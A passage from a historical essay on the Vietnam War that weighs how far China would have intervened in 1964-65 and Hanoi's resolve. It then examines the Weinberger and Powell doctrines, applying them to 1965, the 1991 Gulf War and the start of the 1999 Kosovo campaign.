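Johnson eventually sent about as many troops as Greene had asked for, but he withheld many of the targets for two years or more, along with the blockade of Cambodia and the general call-up of reserves. A defender of the critique can fairly say that Johnson made the commitment the chiefs had said was necessary without adopting the strategy that went with it. But Greene's estimate was a forecast, and American generals had badly misjudged the enemy. General William DePuy, who had helped design the strategy of attrition, conceded decades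 later that the Americans had not known how stubborn the North Vietnamese leaders were. He said their willingness to absorb losses "wasn't even in the same ballpark" as that of the Americans.

### China's promises to Hanoi

Historians could say little about China's intentions until the 1990s, when scholars gained access to some Chinese records. Chen Jian's 1995 article in *The China Quarterly* was one of the first studies to use them, and Zhai's *Beijing and the Vietnam Conflict, 1964-1965* (2014) also draws on them. The records are incomplete, and Beijing restricted access again in the early 2000s. Xiao and Zhang warn in *Reassessment of Beijing’s economic and military aid to Hanoi’s War, 1964–75* that official Chinese histories are almost always biased and present China's aid to Hanoi as selfless.

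On 24 June 1964 Mao Zedong told Van Tien Dung, the North Vietnamese chief of staff, that if the Americans attacked the North, Chinese troops would cross the border as "volunteers", the label China had used for the army it sent to Korea. On 27 July he assured another delegation from Hanoi that after an American attack "the matter will not be yours anymore".

After American aircraft bombed the North following the Gulf of Tonkin incident, Mao became much more careful. On 13 August he told Le Duan, the head of the Vietnamese communist party, that it was a mistake to be too eager to send troops. He asked where Hanoi would want them, how they would cope with the language, and whether Hanoi wanted them at all. In October he told Prime Minister Pham Van Dong that China's air force and navy would stay inactive, and advised him not to provoke the Americans. In January 1965 he admitted to Edgar Snow,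 an American journalist, that his earlier statements about sending troops had been "empty talk". Two days later China's military leadership ordered its forces not to attack American aircraft that strayed into Chinese airspace.

Mao still prepared for war. In August 1964 China moved four air divisions and an anti-aircraft division close to the Vietnamese border, sent Hanoi about fifteen fighter jets, and began building airfields nearby where the North's aircraft could take refuge. It also sent army units to its southern provinces, because its commanders thought they had placed too few troops near the border before the Korean War. That month Mao approved an enormous programme to move factories inland, out of reach of an American attack.

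His attitude hardened again in the spring of 1965, after Rolling Thunder began and American troops landed in the South. According to Xiao and Zhang, he now thought war was inevitable and better fought soon. Rivalry with Moscow also influenced him, because the Soviet Union had begun sending air defence systems to Hanoi and China could not easily claim to lead the world revolution while doing less. In April he cancelled the January order and told his forces to strike American aircraft flying over Hainan, a large Chinese island near the North Vietnamese coast.

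### The warnings to Washington

China had no embassy in Washington, so it sent its warnings through other governments. On 2 April 1965 Premier Zhou Enlai met President Ayub Khan of Pakistan in Karachi. In the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from a Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Pakistani President Ayub Khan*, Ayub says he does not know when the large-scale bombing will end. Zhou asked Ayub to give Johnson a four-point message, which Zhai summarises. China would not start a war with the United States. It would support any country that faced imperialist aggression, and if the United States then attacked China, it would fight to the end. China was prepared, even for nuclear weapons. If the Americans bombed China, the war would have no boundaries.

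The message did not get through at first because Johnson postponed Ayub's visit to Washington, which had been due later that month. Zhou then repeated the points to Subandrio, the Indonesian foreign minister, and on 31 May China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, asked the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing to pass them on, which he did. *Informing the Enemy* (Hershberg and Chen, 2005) examines this exchange of signals. Beijing's use of several diplomatic channels is some evidence that it meant the warning seriously, because a government that only wanted publicity could have relied on its newspapers. In 1950 Washington had ignored Chinese warnings about crossing into North Korea, and neither government wanted to repeat that.

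The message was vaguer than many later accounts suggest. Zhou said plainly what would happen if the United States bombed China. He also said that China would give "support and assistance" to a country under attack, but Washington had to guess what that would include, and he did not say that an American landing in North Vietnam would by itself mean war.

Zhou was franker about American strategy. In the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai and Indonesian Prime Minister Subandrio*, from 28 May, he called gradual escalation "the worst taboo in a military sense", because the Americans took one step and then waited to see what happened. Admiral Sharp held a similar view. Zhou was not a neutral judge, since he wanted to reassure a friendly government that the Americans were blundering, but he had no reason to flatter American airmen.

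### Chinese troops in North Vietnam

In early April 1965 Le Duan and General Giap went to Beijing to ask for pilots, soldiers and engineers. They hoped Chinese pilots would defend Hanoi, protect the main transport routes and confine American bombing to the far south of the country. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, replied that China would send any units Hanoi requested, but no others.

Chinese troops began to arrive in June. About 320,000 served in the North during the war, with as many as 170,000 there at one time. Erik Villard, a historian at the US Army Center of Military History, writes for HistoryNet that about 150,000 served in anti-aircraft divisions and 170,000 in engineering units, which repaired roads, bridges and airfields after American raids. Others built railways, cleared mines and moved supplies. China also agreed to build twelve roads totalling 1,785 kilometres. About 1,100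 Chinese died. None fought on the ground in South Vietnam, and Beijing kept its men well away from the demilitarised zone, where they might have met American troops.

These units affected the war in the South indirectly, by repairing bridges and so freeing Vietnamese soldiers to fight. They also served as a warning, since they wore regular uniforms and let American reconnaissance see and hear them. Zhai agrees with the China scholar Allen Whiting that this visibility made the threat of Chinese intervention credible and helped deter an invasion.

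China held back where direct combat was most likely. On 16 July 1965 its general staff told Hanoi that "the time was not appropriate" to send pilots. The source is a Vietnamese government paper from 1979, when the two countries went to war and Hanoi had every reason to make China look faithless, but Zhai also concludes that the pilots never came. Beijing soon had other doubts. In 1966 Deng Xiaoping, then one of China's most senior leaders, told Le Duan that he did not know whether sending 100,000 people had been good for relations between the two countries, according to Digital History's *Zhou Enlai, Deng Xiaoping, Kang Sheng and Le Duan, Nguyen Duy Trinh*.

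### What would have brought China in

The best evidence on this point is an understanding that Van Tien Dung reached with the Chinese chief of staff, Luo Ruiqing, in Beijing in early June 1965. Under it, China's response would depend on what the Americans did. The last row of the table comes from Zhou's warning.

| American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| The war continues as it was in mid-1965, with bombing of the North | North Vietnam fights by itself, and China sends whatever support it needs |
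| American ships and aircraft support a South Vietnamese attack on the North | China sends naval and air support |
| American ground troops attack the North | Chinese ground troops act as the North's strategic reserve and fight "whenever necessary" |
| American aircraft bomb China | War without boundaries, including on the ground |

The third row leaves much uncertain, since a reserve may never be used. Villard places the threshold for Chinese intervention further north than Zhai does. He thinks that China would have sent only more aid if the Americans had stayed in the lower part of North Vietnam, but that Mao was prepared to send combat units if they had entered the upper part or bombed southern China. A CIA study of the time judged intervention certain only if large American ground forces crossed the 17th parallel, the line between North and South, and a North Vietnamese government that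 could not cope asked for help. These sources all agree that the danger of Chinese intervention rose as American troops came closer to Hanoi and the Chinese border.

The restraints can therefore be sorted by how much risk they avoided. The ban on a full invasion was well founded, because an army marching on Hanoi would probably have met a Chinese one, as MacArthur's had in Korea. On Villard's reading, Westmoreland's proposal to land troops just north of the demilitarised zone was less dangerous, although an American commander who landed there would have had trouble convincing Beijing that he meant to go no further.

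Heavier bombing of the North looks safer still. Under the June understanding, Hanoi would have to face it without Chinese combat troops, and China refused even to send pilots. Johnson therefore seems to have been more cautious about bombing than the Chinese threat required, as long as no bombs fell on China. But he did not have this document, and a stray bomb or a dogfight over the border might have started a war that neither side had planned. Zhou himself told an Albanian visitor in May 1965 that war often developed contrary to people's wishes. Johnson also had to consider the Soviet ships at Haiphong, and the Chinese records don't help assess that risk.

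Zhai, Villard and the CIA do not list an American move into southern Laos among the triggers for Chinese intervention. This supports Summers's plan to block the trail there, but only as an argument from silence. Beijing might have changed its mind if eight divisions had been stationed a few hundred kilometres from its border.

Johnson's caution also made the war in Vietnam harder to win, though it could still be justified if it prevented a war with China. Zhai traces Johnson's gradualism partly to fear of China and quotes the political scientist John Garver, who thought that Beijing had "contributed substantially to Hanoi's eventual victory" by encouraging that strategy.

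The danger of Chinese intervention did not last. After fighting broke out on the Soviet border in March 1969, Mao came to see Moscow as the greater threat, and the last of the large Chinese contingents left Vietnam in July 1970. Nixon's escalation in 1972 is therefore poor evidence of what China would have tolerated in 1965.

### Would China have held back in 1964?

The strongest revisionist argument about China concerns the months before Beijing's position hardened. In *Triumph Forsaken*, Moyar argues that Beijing would probably not have fought if Johnson had acted boldly early on, even by sending troops into the North, and that his visible caution encouraged Hanoi to escalate. Mao's conversations between August 1964 and January 1965 fit this argument well. He had promised troops when an American attack seemed unlikely, but backed away as soon as one seemed possible. *America's Last 'Pivot'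 to Asia*, in The National Interest, describes the work of a Chinese scholar who likewise thinks that Beijing first tried to calm the crisis, and that American analysts concluded China was neither able nor willing to fight.

But Mao was cautious partly because Johnson was. Xiao and Zhang attribute his restraint in late 1964 both to the memory of Korea and to Washington's evident wish not to go too far. When Johnson did escalate in early 1965, with measures far short of an invasion, Mao took a harder line within weeks. A larger escalation might not have made him more cautious, since he had also hesitated in October 1950 before sending his army into Korea.

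There was also a practical obstacle to invading North Vietnam, since the United States had no ground combat units in South Vietnam before March 1965. It would have needed months to assemble an invasion force, and China would have seen the troops arriving. In late 1964 the chiefs were mainly asking for an air campaign, which China was likely to tolerate in any case. Moyar may be right that Beijing was bluffing that autumn, but nobody in Washington was ready to carry out the invasion that the bluff discouraged.

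Historians can learn from these records what Mao told his allies and where he moved his troops, but not what he would have done if he had learned that American divisions were north of the 17th parallel. He may not have known himself. Kort concedes that revisionists have to rely on counterfactual arguments that nobody can prove, and the same is true of anyone who is certain that China would have fought. Historians can still judge whether Johnson's fear was reasonable given what he knew and what was at stake, and for an invasion it clearly was. China had just tested its first atomic bomb, in October 1964, and a one-in-four chance of war with it would have been reason enough to look for another way.

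### Le Duan's war

North Vietnamese sources offer some evidence of how Hanoi would have responded to greater pressure. Lien-Hang Nguyen's *Hanoi's War* (2012) argues that Le Duan had taken control of policy, sidelined Ho Chi Minh and Giap, and silenced colleagues who preferred to build up the North first. The book overturned the common view that Ho and Giap ran the war. Le Duan wanted to win quickly with large offensives that would set off popular uprisings in southern cities. He tried for a decisive victory in 1964, 1968 and 1972, with very heavy losses each time.

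Pierre Asselin's *Hanoi's Road to the Vietnam War* (2013) dates the turn to full-scale war to a meeting of the party's Central Committee in December 1963. Diem was dead, his successors in Saigon were weak, and Le Duan's faction hoped to finish the war before the Americans could intervene in force. This complicates McMaster's claim that Hanoi sent divisions south in response to the limited American raids of 1964 and 1965. The raids may have hastened the decision to send divisions, but Hanoi had chosen to escalate eight months before the first raid.

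Le Duan had already staked his position at home on victory and was unlikely to settle, which counts against the theory behind gradualism. In 1969 Giap mocked American strategists for adding, subtracting and extracting square roots, and said that "arithmetical strategy doesn't work here".

Le Duan's trip to Beijing in April 1965 shows that the bombing alarmed him, which gives some support to the airmen's argument that a harder blow would have changed his mind. But he responded by asking for Chinese pilots and Soviet missiles, not for terms. The Tet Offensive was a harsher test of Hanoi's resolve. By Xiao and Zhang's figures, the communists lost about 32,000 dead and 5,800 captured in two months. Hanoi then agreed to talk to the Americans without consulting Beijing, which was furious. But Hanoi did not give up its aim of taking the South. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put the communist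 military dead for the whole war at 1.1 million.

Those losses show how much Hanoi would bear in a war fought mostly outside its own territory. They are weaker evidence of what it would have done if it had faced losing its capital, because the United States never threatened to take the city. The leaders might have fought on from the hills, as they had against the French, or accepted a ceasefire to save the state they already ruled. A ceasefire would have satisfied Johnson, but forcing one would have required a march on Hanoi, which was the action most likely to bring China into the war.

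### Bui Tin and the trail through Laos

Revisionists often cite Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese colonel who had served on the army's general staff. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1995 that Hanoi could not have won if Johnson had let Westmoreland enter Laos and block the Ho Chi Minh Trail. He also agreed with the airmen that gradual bombing had given the North time to prepare.

His opinion deserves some weight because he knew how much his army relied on the trail and had no stake in defending American generals. But he gave it in an interview twenty years after the war, when he had broken with the Vietnamese government and gone into exile in Paris. He was not reporting a decision or an estimate from Hanoi's files. Like Sharp's memoir, his remark is an experienced officer's view of a campaign that never took place.

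Chinese records give one reason to doubt that a line of troops across Laos would have cut off supplies to the war in the South. Besides using the Ho Chi Minh Trail, Beijing built a secret harbour on Hainan to ship goods to islands off central Vietnam, and it paid for a costly route through Cambodia that carried weapons, ammunition, food and medicine. Troops in Laos would have left both routes open, and the guerrillas needed so little from outside that even small shipments would have mattered. North Vietnam's regular divisions needed much more, and their men also had to get past the line, so Bui Tin's argument is most convincing for them.

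## The Weinberger and Powell doctrines

### The Army turns back to Europe

The American armed forces had to decide what to do differently after Vietnam long before scholars could read the Chinese and Vietnamese records. The French army had faced the same problem after losing Indochina. It collected 1,400 reports from officers of all ranks and in 1955 published a frank three-volume study of what had gone wrong. *Avoiding Vietnam* (Crane, 2002) contrasts this with the US Army's studies from the 1970s. Generals wrote most of them and, despite some sharp criticism, dwelt on what their own organisations had done well.

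The Army soon turned its attention to a possible war with the Soviet Union in Europe. General DePuy, who had helped design the strategy of attrition, took charge of training and doctrine in July 1973. The Arab-Israeli war that October gave him fresh data on modern weapons. In 1976 he and a small team finished a field manual that concentrated on heavy combat in Europe. He wanted it to "expunge" the experience of Vietnam. In the 1970s the staff of the Special Operations School at Fort Bragg also had orders to throw away their files on counterinsurgency, the work of defeating guerrillas and winning over the people they live among.

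The Army had good reason for the change. A Soviet attack in Europe would have been far more dangerous to the United States than another guerrilla war, and the army that trained to meet such an attack beat Iraq quickly in 1991. But the Army was now poorly prepared for another war like Vietnam, which gave it a strong interest in rules that would keep it out of one.

General Abrams, who became Army chief after commanding in Vietnam, may have tried to build such a rule into the Army itself. He moved so many essential units into the reserves that no president could fight a large war without calling them up, which Johnson had refused to do. Abrams's subordinates later claimed that this was his purpose, but Crane finds the documents unclear, and James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, remembered Abrams as a model of deference to civilians. In any case, the check proved weak, as later presidents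 sent troops to the Balkans and called up the reservists they needed.

General Edward Meyer, Army chief until 1983, helped edit early versions of Summers's *On Strategy* and drew up his own rules for when the country should use force. Crane treats these rules as the forerunner of the tests that Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, announced in 1984.

### Lebanon

The immediate cause of Weinberger's speech was a failed mission in Lebanon. After Israel invaded the country in 1982, Secretary of State George Shultz and the National Security Council staff wanted American troops to join a multinational force to help stabilise it. Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs objected that the troops would have no defined objective. Reagan sided with Shultz and sent 1,200 marines to Beirut airport, in the middle of a civil war.

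On 23 October 1983 a truck bomb destroyed the marines' barracks and killed 241 Americans. Reagan withdrew the remaining marines in February 1984, over Shultz's objections. Weinberger's military assistant, Major General Colin Powell, later called the mission "goofy from the beginning". *Why We Should Fight* (Schake, 2026) quotes the remark in its history of the doctrine.

The two secretaries explained the failure differently. Weinberger said that the marines had gone in armed only for self-defence, so when the peace collapsed the government had to equip them for combat or bring them home. In *Power and Diplomacy in the 1980s*, a speech he gave that April, Shultz (1984) complained that "legislative and other inhibitions" had "hamstrung" the military effort. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end a military operation within 60 days unless Congress extends it. Shultz thought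 that Syria, which had its own ambitions in Lebanon, could tell from the debate in Congress that the Americans would not stay.

Shultz's complaint is close to the critique of the Vietnam War, except that he blamed Congress for restricting the president, not the president for restricting the generals. Shultz, the leading advocate of small military operations, thought that politicians had tied the marines' hands, while Weinberger thought the marines should never have been there.

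### Weinberger's six tests

Weinberger set out his answer at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 November 1984. In Weinberger (1984), in *The Uses of Military Power*, the tests for sending American troops into combat abroad are these:

1. The engagement must be vital to the national interest of the United States or its allies.
2. The government must commit troops wholeheartedly and with the clear intention of winning. If it is unwilling to commit the forces or resources its objectives require, it should commit none.
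3. It must have clearly defined political and military objectives, know precisely how its forces can achieve them, and send the forces needed.
4. It must keep reassessing whether the size, composition and placing of its forces still suit its objectives, and adjust them if necessary.
5. It must have reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress, which requires candour about the threat.
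6. Combat must be a last resort.

Vietnam is a recurring subject of the speech. Weinberger said that the government had in effect asked its troops there "not to win, but just to be there". He hoped the tests would prevent a "gradualist incremental approach, which almost always means the use of insufficient force".

Admiral Sharp had concluded from the same history that political leaders should have lifted the restraints and let the military win, whereas Weinberger concluded that a government unwilling to do what winning takes should stay out. Weinberger's rule is easier to defend than Sharp's account of the war because it does not depend on the four claims. A historian who thinks that no campaign could have saved South Vietnam without intolerable sacrifices has even more reason to accept the rule. *The Washington Post*, which gave the Weinberger Doctrine its name two days later, wrote that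 he was "simply distilling the post-Vietnam consensus".

Summaries of the doctrine often omit part of the test on winning. Weinberger added that where a situation needed only limited force, the government "should not hesitate to commit forces sized accordingly". His example was Hitler's move into the demilitarised Rhineland, which he thought small combat forces might have stopped. *Back to the Weinberger-Powell Doctrine?* (Record, 2007), one of the best-known criticisms, reprints the tests without the sentence on limited force. With that sentence included, the test calls for matching force to objectives, and a small force is acceptable if it is enough for a small objective. However, Weinberger invited a harsher reading elsewhere in the speech by speaking of committing "every ounce of strength necessary to win".

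The tests also restrict going to war much more than they restrict how political leaders may run one. Weinberger meant them for a government "weighing the use" of combat forces, and he called them a note of caution to observe beforehand. Only the reassessment test deals mainly with a war already under way. None specifies who chooses targets, whether an enemy may keep a sanctuary, or what rules of engagement the troops should follow. A president could meet all six and still forbid air strikes near a border, as long as the permitted force could achieve the objective.

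The just war tradition, the main body of Western moral thought about war, covers both when a state may fight and how it may fight. A contributor to *The Recourse to War* (Sabrosky and Sloane, 1989), the Army War College's appraisal of the doctrine, argues that Weinberger's tests are consistent with that tradition, but the tests deal almost entirely with the decision to fight. Weinberger also disliked restraints during a war, though he did not turn that opinion into a test. According to Record, he thought Truman "seriously wrong" to limit MacArthur's freedom of movement in Korea.

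### Powell's version

Powell had read a draft of Weinberger's speech and went with him when he gave it. Powell, who had served in Vietnam, wrote in his 1995 memoir, *My American Journey*, that officers of his generation had vowed not to "quietly acquiesce in half-hearted warfare for half-baked reasons". He thought the worst failing of the senior generals in Vietnam was never telling the president that the war was unwinnable the way they were fighting it.

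As chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 1989, Powell became so closely associated with the tests that people began to call them the Powell Doctrine. He himself rejected the idea of a doctrine. Powell (1992), in *U.S. Forces*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, warned that a fixed set of rules for going to war was dangerous because it would tell an enemy what to expect. Such rules could also fail when circumstances changed, like a plan to escape every fire by the lift. He preferred a list of questions:

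- Is the political objective important, clearly defined and understood?
- Have all non-violent means failed?
- Will military force achieve the objective, and at what cost?
- Has anyone analysed the gains and risks?
- Once force has changed the situation, how might it develop, and with what consequences?

Powell distrusted experts who proposed "a little surgical bombing or a limited attack". When the attack failed, he wrote, new experts would recommend a little more, as they had in Vietnam. But he accepted that decisive means were not always possible, and that a government might reasonably want "something short of winning", as with the American air strikes on Libya in 1986. Even then, he wrote, the government should have a clear objective and achieve it quickly.

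Decisive force, an exit strategy and international support distinguish the Powell Doctrine from Weinberger's tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weinberger Doctrine* (2014), a sympathetic history, doubts that decisive force was new, since Weinberger had already asked for enough troops to win. But Powell wanted more troops than victory seemed to require. Schake explains that because chance affects the outcome of any war, a government that wants to be sure of winning needs a wide margin for error. Gradualism follows the opposite reasoning and requires a state to hold back most of its force.

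Requiring an exit strategy limits the aims for which force can be used. Powell defended the decision not to march on Baghdad after the liberation of Kuwait in 1991, arguing that capturing the city would have led to years of occupation. He wanted narrow aims so that the military could pursue them with as much force as it liked, which means he did not oppose limited war as such. International support does not appear among the questions he posed in 1992, but Schake counts it as one of his innovations, and the coalition against Iraq had it.

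### All-or-nothing and limited force

The argument between Weinberger and Shultz was part of an older disagreement. In *The Logic of Force*, a history of limited war in American foreign policy, Gacek (1994) describes an all-or-nothing school, which holds that a government that uses force at all should use as much as it needs to achieve decisive military objectives. He contrasts it with a limited-force school, which accepts that some limits may be necessary.

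The schools differ most when the force needed for victory would bring losses or risks that victory doesn't justify. An all-or-nothing strategist would stay out of such a war, while a limited-force strategist might fight with less force for a smaller goal. Truman did the latter in Korea after China entered the war, and South Korea survived.

The historian Adrian Lewis, whom Record quotes, argues that in the Korean War the Weinberger Doctrine would have required the Americans to destroy the Chinese army in North Korea and advance to the Yalu, which would have meant using nuclear weapons. That follows only if winning means destroying the enemy. If winning means achieving the government's objectives, as the doctrine's second test suggests, Truman could have limited his aim to defending South Korea and sent enough forces to do it. Weinberger's speech supports both readings, and much of the disagreement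 over the doctrine comes from this ambiguity.

### Threats and small uses of force

Shultz agreed with much of what Weinberger would later say. He called it "undeniably true" that the United States should not fight without a clear mission, solid public backing and enough resources to finish. But he expected most future conflicts to fall between total war and total peace, and few to be as clear or as quick as the 1983 invasion of Grenada. He argued that the need to avoid unwinnable wars did not justify ruling out every war that would be difficult.

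Shultz's deeper objection was that American negotiators have little leverage unless the other side believes the United States might use force. If the country will fight only for vital interests and only on a large scale, an opponent can safely take something of lesser value. A government known to be willing to use a small amount of force can deter such moves and may never have to use it. Shortly after Weinberger's speech, Shultz also said that there was "no such thing as guaranteed public support in advance". In his memoirs he dismissed the doctrine as "the Vietnam syndrome in spades".

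Weinberger replied that advocates of small deployments expected the mere presence of American troops to solve a problem. If the enemy responded by sending more troops, as Hanoi did in 1965, the government would have to escalate too or back down, and it could end up in a large war without having decided to fight one.

Lebanon weakens Shultz's case, because a small force deployed there in support of diplomacy failed to impress Syria. Blaming Congress for weakening the force would not fully answer this problem, because open argument over military operations is a permanent part of American politics, and a threat that works only when Congress keeps quiet is not very credible. Shultz had a stronger argument about the risk of announcing strict conditions in public. Weinberger tried to reduce that risk by refusing to say which regions the United States would not defend, because he thought the country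 had mistakenly signaled in 1950 that it would not defend Korea. Powell's objection to fixed rules shows that he saw the risk too.

Les Aspin, a Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee before becoming defence secretary in January 1993, made a more practical case for what he called the "Limited Objectives" school. He said that its all-or-nothing rivals would not use force unless they were ready to "put the pedal to the floor". He thought that under their rules the country would use its armed forces "only very, very rarely", and that taxpayers might refuse to spend $200 billion or more a year on them.

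In *The Weinberger Doctrine*, a defence of the tests, Porter (2013) replies that armed forces are useful even when idle, because they deter attacks and insure against surprises. This answers Aspin's point about value for money, though it may not persuade the voters he was worried about. In any case, an army's expense is not evidence that a small attack will work.

Bill Clinton's administration later loosened the conditions. William Perry, Aspin's successor, allowed force for "important but not vital" interests, and in 1996 Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, listed seven circumstances that might justify it. They included defending key economic interests and maintaining America's reputation for reliability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Lake Doctrine* (1996) objected that the list "doesn't exclude much".

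### Who sets the conditions

Other critics were more concerned with who set the conditions than with the conditions themselves. Soldiers now seemed to be restricting civilians, the reverse of the complaint about the Vietnam War. Newland and Johnson, who also contributed to the War College volume, worried that the tests "seemed to institutionalize" the military's traditional reluctance to go to war. In 1992 the strategist Edward Luttwak called the Powell Doctrine "an extreme case of bureaucratic self-protection". His charge resembles Buzzanco's account of the generals of the 1960s.

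The objection is weak against Weinberger, a civilian Reagan appointee whose principles Reagan later adopted almost word for word. It is stronger against Powell, who was a serving general when he published his essay. Record notes that the essay came out between Clinton's election and his inauguration, and reads it as a veiled warning against intervening in Yugoslavia.

Porter answers that officers have a duty to advise on whether to fight as well as how. They surely do, and McMaster blames the Joint Chiefs of 1965 for neglecting that duty. But a president can quietly reject private advice, whereas it is politically risky to reject conditions that a famous general has set publicly. That risk did not stop Clinton from sending troops to Haiti and the Balkans.

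By 1995 some senior officers also disliked Powell's doctrine, especially in the Navy and the Marine Corps, because those services had long specialised in small operations in support of diplomacy. Opinion shifted in the doctrine's favour after Iraq and Afghanistan. *A Second Look at the Powell Doctrine*, published in War on the Rocks, describes the benefits of conditions like Powell's as "far more apparent", although its author had once objected to senior officers setting them.

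### Record's assessment

Jeffrey Record, a professor at the Air War College, had served in Vietnam as a civilian adviser on village security. In 2007, when the war in Iraq seemed to have vindicated Powell, he wrote that the doctrine had five weaknesses.

The Weinberger doctrine does not define a vital interest. Presidents have described every major war since 1945 as vital, and great powers often fight for less. Clear objectives do not guarantee success, and they can change during a war. The last two years of the Korean War were largely about whether to send Chinese prisoners home against their will, an issue no one had foreseen in 1950. Public support at the start of a war can disappear if the war goes badly. Record also argues that war should occasionally be an early resort, as it should have been against Hitler. Weinberger's own Rhineland example supports this argument, since sending troops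 in 1936 would hardly have been a last resort.

Record's fifth point, which he considers the most important, is that quick and decisive victories are rare "except against the weakest and dumbest of enemies". A sensible opponent who has seen American firepower will avoid open battle and drag the war out, as Hanoi did. Record concludes that the doctrine suits an age of conventional wars that has largely passed, and that it serves as an excuse for inaction.

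This argument is a weak objection to the doctrine, though it is a good reason not to expect decisive victories. If decisive force seldom works against guerrillas, a government that applies the doctrine's tests will seldom fight them, which is what Weinberger wanted. Record himself ends by advising Americans to think "more than twice" before entering such wars.

His argument would be stronger if the United States often had no choice about going to war, but Porter denies this. He argues that an enemy can influence how a war is fought, but that a distant, nuclear-armed power can nearly always decide whether to send an army. He points out that Reagan pulled out of Beirut after the bombing when he could have begun a larger war, and that few people now call this a great blunder. Schake uses the tests to condemn Donald Trump's war on Iran and treats them as a guide to choosing wars, but concedes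 that following them does not guarantee success.

### The tests applied to 1965

J. William Fulbright, who had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee during the war, and the political scientist Seth Tillman called the tests "so broad and subjective" that they would hardly have been a serious obstacle to entering Vietnam. The obvious date to apply them to is July 1965, when Johnson decided on the first of his large troop increases.

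Three of the tests would have done little to settle whether the United States should fight in Vietnam. Johnson's advisers believed that losing South Vietnam would damage American credibility everywhere, so they would have called the interest vital, and Weinberger gave no definition that could prove them wrong. They could also have called combat a last resort, because years of money, weapons and advisers had failed and the South was close to collapse. The remaining alternative was to accept defeat or a settlement likely to lead to it, and Weinberger's test does not specify whether a government must prefer that to war.

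Johnson would also have appeared to have enough support at home in 1965. Congress had authorised force in August 1964, and most of the public backed the war at first. Johnson does worse on candour, which Weinberger made a condition of public support. He did not call up the reserves, which would have shown Americans how large a war he was starting. But a president who is less than candid with the public is unlikely to judge that he has failed this test.

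The test on winning is much harder to pass. The chiefs expected a long war and wanted heavier bombing than Johnson would allow. Under this test, a president who took their estimate seriously but would not provide what they said was necessary should have sent no troops. Johnson's best defence would have been Westmoreland's more hopeful plan for winning inside South Vietnam. Whether he passes depends on whether he believed Westmoreland or the chiefs, and the test provides no way to judge their forecasts.

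Weinberger's test on objectives required a clear political aim, military objectives, and precise knowledge of how the troops would achieve them. Johnson seems to have met only the first requirement. Charles Brower, a military writer whom Crane cites, argues that Johnson's political aim was clear. Like every president since Truman, he wanted an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. But Maxwell Taylor's unanswered cable of that spring, about what the arriving troops were to do, suggests that Washington had neither military objectives nor precise knowledge of how the troops would achieve them. Of the six tests, this is the one Johnson most clearly failed, because judging it requires no forecast about Hanoi or China.

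The test on reassessment would have applied later in the war. Weinberger wanted leaders to keep asking whether a war was in the national interest. If it was, "then we must win", and if not, the country should not be fighting. In 1966 or 1967 Johnson would still have answered yes, so a test meant to keep the country out of another Vietnam would have pushed him towards escalation and could have enlarged the war.

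Fulbright and Tillman were therefore right about most of the tests, but not all. The parts most likely to have stopped Johnson required specific answers, such as what the troops would do and what resources they would need. Powell's question about what would follow the use of force also requires a specific answer. In 1965 it would have meant asking whether the government in Saigon could survive after the Americans left.

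## Later wars as tests of the lesson

### The Gulf War of 1991

The first large war the United States fought after Weinberger's speech was against Iraq, which had seized Kuwait in August 1990. In most respects President George H. W. Bush kept his promise that American troops would not have one hand tied behind their back. He sent more than half a million troops and left the planning largely to their commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf. Aircraft attacked command posts, power stations and telephone exchanges in Baghdad from the first night. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) counts more than 50 targets in the first 90 minutes of this campaign and over 150 in the first day. The Joint Chiefs' 1964 plan for bombing North Vietnam had allowed 16 days for 94 targets. After nearly six weeks of bombing, a ground attack drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 100 hours. Fewer than 150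 Americans were killed in action.

Bush also set limits, and his commanders disliked some of them. Schwarzkopf thought Iraq's Scud missiles militarily unimportant, but when Iraq fired them at Israeli cities, the administration made him divert many aircraft to hunt for the launchers. It feared that Israel would enter the war and that Arab members of the coalition would then leave. On 13 February American bombs killed several hundred civilians in a Baghdad shelter that planners had taken for a command post. Powell then began reviewing targets in the capital, and few more raids on the city centre followed.

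The most important limit was on the war's aim. Bush wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped when it was out, although the road to Baghdad was open. His Arab partners had not joined a war to overthrow Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, and Powell expected years of occupation if the army went on. Stopping there let part of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, escape and help Saddam crush the uprisings that followed, and it left American aircraft patrolling Iraqi skies for the next twelve years.

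In 2003 his son, President George W. Bush, sent the army to Baghdad. It took the city in about three weeks, then spent most of the next eight years fighting insurgents, and nearly 4,500 Americans died. That makes the restraint of 1991 look wise but doesn't prove it was, because the force of 2003 was much smaller and Washington had planned badly for the occupation.

The Gulf War is the best evidence for the critique. President George H. W. Bush gave his generals nearly everything they asked for, and they won quickly. But Iraq's army was massed in open desert, where aircraft could find it, and it was trying to hold territory, the kind of plan that bombing disrupts best. The Soviet Union had voted for the United Nations resolution that authorised the war, so Bush could bomb Baghdad without the fear of a wider war that Johnson had about bombing Hanoi. Once the Iraqis had left, Kuwait also had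 a government ready to return, oil money and no insurgency, unlike South Vietnam in 1965.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's war over Kosovo ignored most of what Weinberger and Powell had recommended, and it ended in a settlement largely on NATO's terms. Serbian forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, a province of Serbia, and driving civilians from their homes. On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, then a federation of Serbia and Montenegro, to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw the forces.

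NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia began on a small scale because many officials expected Slobodan Milošević to give way within days. President Bill Clinton announced on the first evening that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. The larger allied governments vetted sensitive targets, and pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Serbian weapons but too high to see much of what was happening in the villages. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, had wanted to attack Belgrade's power supply and bridges on the first night. His complaint about the slow start was essentially the one Admiral Sharp had made about the bombing of North Vietnam.

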